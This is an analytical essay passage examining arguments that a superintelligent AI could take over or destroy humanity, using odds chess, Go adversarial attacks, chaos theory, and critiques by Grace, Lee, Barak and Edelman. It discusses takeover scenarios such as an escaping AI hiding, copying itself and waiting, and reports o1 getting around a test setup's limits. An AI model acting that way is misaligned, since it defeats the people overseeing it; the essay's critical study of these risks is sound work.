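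A better substitute would be a record of contests in which people did resist. Before an AI attacks a computer network in an exercise, the defenders could list every method of attack they can think of and block them all. The claim that an AI "would think of something else" would begin to gain support if increasingly capable AIs kept getting in by unlisted methods, and would lose support if the blocks kept them out. Researchers could run similar contests in negotiation, business or war games, and give the human side AI tools as well. These results would bear on premises 3 and 4. For premise 2, the useful evidence is whether misbehaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable, and whether models behave the same when they believe nobody is testing them.

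Believers can also make their claim easier to test by saying when the AI would lose. A chess engine left with only its king against a king and queen will lose to any competent player, however well it plays. Yudkowsky accepts such limits for tic-tac-toe and for fairly weak AIs in sealed computers, but he says much less about which real situations would be hopeless for a strong AI. Someone who can't describe any such situation is using Vingean uncertainty in the way critics object to.

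In its 2024 system card for o1, a safety report on the model, OpenAI disclosed that o1 had got around the limits of a test setup. The incident shows that an AI well short of superintelligence can sometimes do things its testers didn't mean to allow, but not that the model had a goal of gaining power or could have kept going once people tried to stop it. It fits the middle range that Barnett and colleagues describe, since OpenAI found out what had happened and was still able to report it.

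### Three attempts at a pathway

Many people who hear the argument ask for a takeover pathway, a step-by-step account of how an AI would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky has given several such accounts.

In point 2 of *AGI Ruin*, an AI with internet access pays or tricks people into making the first parts of a microscopic factory. The factory builds tiny machines that copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. Showing that it would choose a different plan therefore doesn't answer him. But a lower bound has to be achievable. If machines of this kind can't work, or if an AI couldn't develop them without years of laboratory experiments that people would notice, the scenario doesn't establish a lower bound.

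After Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk, the host asked him to describe one or two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this was hard to do, and compared it to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People might build it, but they would be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know the relation between temperature and pressure that it uses. He then mentioned extreme powers of persuasion, engineered viruses and artificial materials stronger than anything in biology, and warned that his suggestions would get harder to follow the further he went. When the host asked how likely such a pathway was, Yudkowsky replied, "Which part? That they're smarter than I am?" The audience laughed, and the host moved on to why an AI would want to do any of this.

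The air conditioner shows that people can have a complete plan and still not see what it will do. How far this applies today depends on how much people still don't know. Physicists understand heat and pressure very well, so a modern engineer is in a far better position than an eleventh-century craftsman. Yudkowsky's example is more convincing when applied to human brains, which scientists understand less well.

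The longest pathway is in chapters 7 to 9 of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic, which escapes, secretly gathers resources and eventually brings about the end of humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write. They don't offer it as a forecast, and say they can't list future breakthroughs in order, just as they can't predict the exact weather a month ahead. On the same site, a list of answers about the story describes the ending as their "actual best guess" at what is physically possible.

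They also slowed the story down on purpose. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have skipped most of the middle. They thought this was entirely plausible but would have felt less plausible to readers. They chose events partly for how believable they would seem, so readers shouldn't treat the story's persuasiveness as evidence.

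Some details of the Sable scenario are easy to replace. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made in a video retelling, which leaves out Sable's humanlike long-term memory for simplicity. The video's makers think that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation.

### The trouble with details

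Critics call Yudkowsky and his allies evasive if they refuse to tell a specific story of catastrophe, and attack the details as improbable if they do tell one. Grey and Segerie describe some concrete stories, though they say that Vingean uncertainty makes such stories hard to write and that keeping them from sounding like science fiction is even harder.

The critics are right that adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, because the story is true only if everything in it happens. Any detail that isn't certain makes it less probable. If a plan has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of working.

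The AI's chance of winning could be higher than 11 per cent if it had more than one plan. With 20 independent plans like that one, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.89^20, or about 90 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they write that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one. An AI could also switch plans when something went wrong, so long as the failure didn't alert anyone.

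But the 90 per cent depends on the plans being independent. Suppose that all 20 require the AI to run power stations and chip factories without human help, and that it has a 30 per cent chance of managing this in time. Then its chance of winning is at most 30 per cent, however many plans it has. Finding a shared step like this requires writing out some of the pathways, so critics are entitled to ask for them even though any single one is unlikely to come true.

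Pathways also matter to anyone who wants to prevent a takeover. The amateur in Grey and Segerie's example doesn't need to know Carlsen's moves, because he can keep his savings by declining to play. A government that expects someone to build a superintelligence has to decide which laboratories to inspect and which computer systems to disconnect, and "it would think of something" doesn't help it decide. Closing the known routes might still be worthwhile if it meant that only a much more capable AI could win, since this would give people more time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe such defences could hold against a superintelligence, so they want governments to agree that nobody may build one. To justify that policy, they need to convince governments that at least one route exists, but they don't need to know which one the AI would take.

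## Whether greater intelligence is enough to win

Unlike Stockfish, a new superintelligence would start at a disadvantage, without an army, land or legal rights, in a world that people run. Premises 3 and 4 together imply that it would win anyway. Games at odds, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing, are one way to study such contests.

### An amateur with an extra queen

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), asked how many pieces Stockfish would have to start without before he could beat it. His rating is about 1,100 and Stockfish 14's is about 3,550, which gives him roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning with equal pieces.

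At queen odds he lost only one game in ten, by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (a pawn is 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Trading off all the knights and bishops would raise that lead to 50 per cent (27 against 18) and leave far fewer pieces for setting traps. When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, he won about half the time, though he describes only four games. At rook odds he needed about 50 games to win once, a rate of 2 per cent. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, and by then he had usually lost most of his lead.

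He was answering Miles's comparison of humanity to an amateur facing a master. If a superior player could always be expected to win, he argued, Stockfish would have won at queen odds too. He is right, but his percentages depend heavily on the engine.

### An engine built to play from behind

Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses to the best replies, so it has little reason to prefer a line in which a human would probably go wrong. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the alternative, which is to play for the opponent's likely mistakes. If you choose at random, nobody can exploit you, but you win only a third of the rounds against someone who always throws rock. You could win every round by always throwing paper, but your opponent might notice.

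Suppose an engine is losing to a human and has two possible moves. One is solid but loses slowly. The other loses at once, but only to a single hard-to-see reply. An engine that expects its opponent to play perfectly chooses the solid move and very probably loses. But if humans find the right reply only, say, one time in five, the tricky move works four times in five.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces against human-like opponents. These versions avoid even trades and aim for pawn structures that people have rarely seen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run them, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Sadler, another grandmaster, says the engine often has to weaken its position further by sacrificing a couple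 of pawns to create chances of winning.

Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an early success against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds. The best earlier result against grandmasters at that handicap and speed was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Leela later played stronger opponents.

| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Human's time | Result |
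|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | Leela won 13, drew 2, lost 1 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | Leela won 7, drew 5, lost 2 |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | Xiong won 20 to 14 |
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

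Nakamura is one of the best fast players in the world. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, points out that Nakamura's 12.5 per cent at knight odds was a good score, since other players in the world's top 50 had managed 4 per cent in 80 games. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in even faster games. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes him as saying of the knight-odds games, "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." When he moved on to rook odds, the larger handicap helped him less than he had expected.

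Kaufman misjudged a handicap too. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the queen-for-knight challenge, in which he offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score above 50 per cent over 30 games. After 300 games Leela had scored more than 86 per cent, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong won the prize after a losing first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close.

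### What extra time is worth

Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, so a slower game gives more thinking time only to the human. Its traps are mostly deep complications that a master can see through with enough time. The last row of the table comes from a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, where Leela played about 600 points worse than in its rook-odds blitz games against top grandmasters, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). It was still hard to beat. Every human winner scored at least 97 per cent on a Lichess program that rates moves for accuracy, and some players who scored over 90 per cent lost.

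At this slow speed, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even at rook odds and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. At queen odds in blitz, breaking even takes nearly the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. If slow play is also worth 600 points to the human at queen odds, which is a guess, titotal would still be hundreds of points too weak to break even against Leela with the handicap that let him easily beat Stockfish.

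Some of the online figures probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who lose keep trying. One reader who had played about 15 normal games of chess in their life beat Leela within about ten attempts when it played without its bishops and knights.

So titotal was right that no skill can overcome some handicaps, but his numbers were wrong. People misjudged where those handicaps begin because they based their guesses on an engine that wasn't designed to play at odds. Leela probably isn't the best possible odds player either. For the same reason, if today's AIs can't overcome some real-world disadvantage, that doesn't show that a better one couldn't.

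A lead in material is also worth less to a weak player. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman values an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points for an International Master and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Humanity's armies and factories would help only if people noticed the conflict in time and used them well. The effect of thinking time also works against humans, since in a real conflict the AI could probably think longer between moves.

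### A blind spot in a superhuman program

In Go, by contrast, weaker players have beaten a superhuman program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it, yet it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo without a handicap. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo himself.

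In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried to repair the fault in three ways: training on the kind of position the attacks exploit, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that the side with more general skill always wins. But the attackers found the flaw by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. People could search a dangerous AI for blind spots this way while they were testing it safely, but they couldn't count on doing so once it was resisting them.

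### From intelligence to power

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), doubts that intelligence beats other advantages even without such flaws. Grace notes that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and an AI might have none of them.

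She also doubts that humans came to dominate other animals through individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because millions of people built up and shared knowledge. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann among them. She therefore wouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

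This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a single, slightly superhuman AI, but a much weaker one against an AI that can run many copies of itself. Grace's best guess is that AIs would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. She also thinks a lot depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total. If all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations, they probably could.

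In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the journalist Timothy Lee similarly argues that Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge of the Second World War because they controlled the resources, even though Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, who helped win it, were more brilliant. That is true, but neither scientist was trying to seize power.

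Lee's better objection is that a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. The book argues that AI systems are too complicated for their makers to predict, because engineers grow them instead of designing them. Lee replies that living things are grown too, and asks why a superintelligence should be able to redesign them in a week. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would extract far more from existing data, design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. This would save a lot of time, but nobody knows whether it would save enough.

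Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* attacks the idea that there is little room above human ability. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master. He loses, doesn't understand how badly he played, and blames luck. Later he insists that nothing could be truly smarter than a human, because he can't think of anything it would know that he doesn't. The story is a fair warning that people can't judge how much better than them something could be by trying to imagine what it would know. But Lee accepts that AI will surpass human intelligence, and Grace guesses that many tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. They doubt that greater intelligence would bring enough power to win, and Yudkowsky stipulates the answer to that question by having tiny robots kill Humman at the end of the story.

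### Chaos and long plans

Some things are impossible for any intelligence to predict. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, describes a ball bouncing among three round disks. If you are slightly wrong about the ball's path, it hits the curved disk at a slightly different point than you expected. The bounce doubles the error in angle, and the error grows as the ball travels to the next disk. If each disk has radius R and the gap between disks is L, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

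An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, therefore grows after 12 bounces to 10^-10 × 5^12 metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Better instruments help little. If you can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, you can predict about three bounces, and making the measurement a million times more precise adds fewer than nine.

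In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply this idea to strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but they think companies, wars and countries are chaotic enough that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans get longer. They cite army entrance tests of Swedish men, in which future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and future heads of large companies about 0.85, although the company heads later earned three times as much.

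AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation for the Swedish figures, that companies may trade some intelligence for charisma. It agrees that chaos rules out stories in which an AI wins by saying something that slightly changes someone's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events. But it argues that people with narrower AI tools would probably still be outmatched, because they are bad at many things that aren't chaotic.

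*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument proves too much, since humans live in the same chaotic world and still carry out long plans. Humans can also control things they can't predict. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, even though it otherwise swings chaotically. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A sensible AI would likewise choose plans that work however the details turn out, and correct them as it went. Chaos makes elaborate schemes less likely but offers little protection against simple ones.

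### Humans with AIs of their own

Barak and Edelman also argue, much as Hotz does, that the AI's opponents would be humans with AI tools. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the second would have much of an advantage. Lee makes the point with chess, where you can get about an even score against any engine by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends.

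This is a strong objection to picturing all of humanity as a lone amateur. But a person who only copies an engine's moves contributes nothing. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and engines used to beat engines playing alone, and that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the humans no longer helped. Humman has the same problem when he offers to become the master's playing partner, since explaining a question to him would take longer than answering it.

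People who depend on an AI in this way are safe only if it is nearly as capable as the hostile one and is on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would know how to steer any of these systems well enough, so the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus replies that steering may be easier than they think, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The dispute about power therefore depends partly on the dispute about goals in premise 2.

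### Hiding, waiting and keeping the lights on

titotal concedes that the real world has secrets, betrayals, new technology and many more possible strategies than chess, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But he says it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm. In chess both players know that the game has started, but his readers answered that a superintelligence wouldn't let anyone discover a conflict before it was sure of winning. One pointed out that computer opponents in strategy games often get a lot of extra resources, and good human players beat them anyway.

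An AI that hides could first improve its position by earning money, copying itself or making allies, but each step is a chance to catch it. Kraus applies this reasoning to the book's story of Sable. Better security at the company might have stopped Sable from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at biological laboratories might have stopped the plague it starts. Cheap language models could also read a suspect AI's messages and memories around the clock.

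Heninger's second argument, on the AI Impacts blog, is that an AI that killed everyone might not survive long itself. AIs depend on a power grid that people run and on chips that last about five to seven years. Making new chips takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge involved is in the heads of particular engineers. An AI could learn to do all this, but it couldn't be confident of success without practice, and a chip factory would be much harder to hide than the AI's intentions.

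This is a good reason to doubt that an AI with long-term goals would kill everyone soon after becoming able to, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would do so later. People want automated factories and power stations for their own purposes, so the AI might only have to wait for people to build the ones it needs and ask it to run them.

### Tasks with answers that can be checked

An AI could be brilliant at some of the tasks a takeover needs and poor at others. People can judge software or a bridge design on its own, but they can't confidently judge a strategy for a company or a country until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest at work that people can check, partly because of how AIs learn by trial and error. If an AI is rewarded only at the end of a plan, and any step might ruin the plan, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as plans get longer.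 If each step had a 5 per cent chance of ruining the plan, a 10-step plan would work about 60 per cent of the time and a 100-step plan about 0.6 per cent. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that in the real world.

A reader of their essay objected that science needs long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but the outline wasn't obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An AI that could run whole research programmes might therefore learn long-term planning along the way.

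The book's story begins with Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Kraus finds it implausible that the rest of its world has changed so little by then, with no real safety testing by Sable's makers and no meaningful regulation. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, so Sable's talent for proofs is also weak evidence that it could plan a takeover.

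Some parts of a takeover would give quick feedback. An AI that breaks into a computer finds out immediately whether it has succeeded, and it can practise on copies of the system. Other parts, such as keeping a conspiracy secret for years or judging when it is safe to do without human engineers, offer few chances to practise, and one serious mistake may end the attempt. If AIs stay weaker at these tasks, people may keep an advantage where failure would do the most damage to a hostile AI's plans. But an AI could be much worse at strategy than at mathematics and still be better at strategy than people are.
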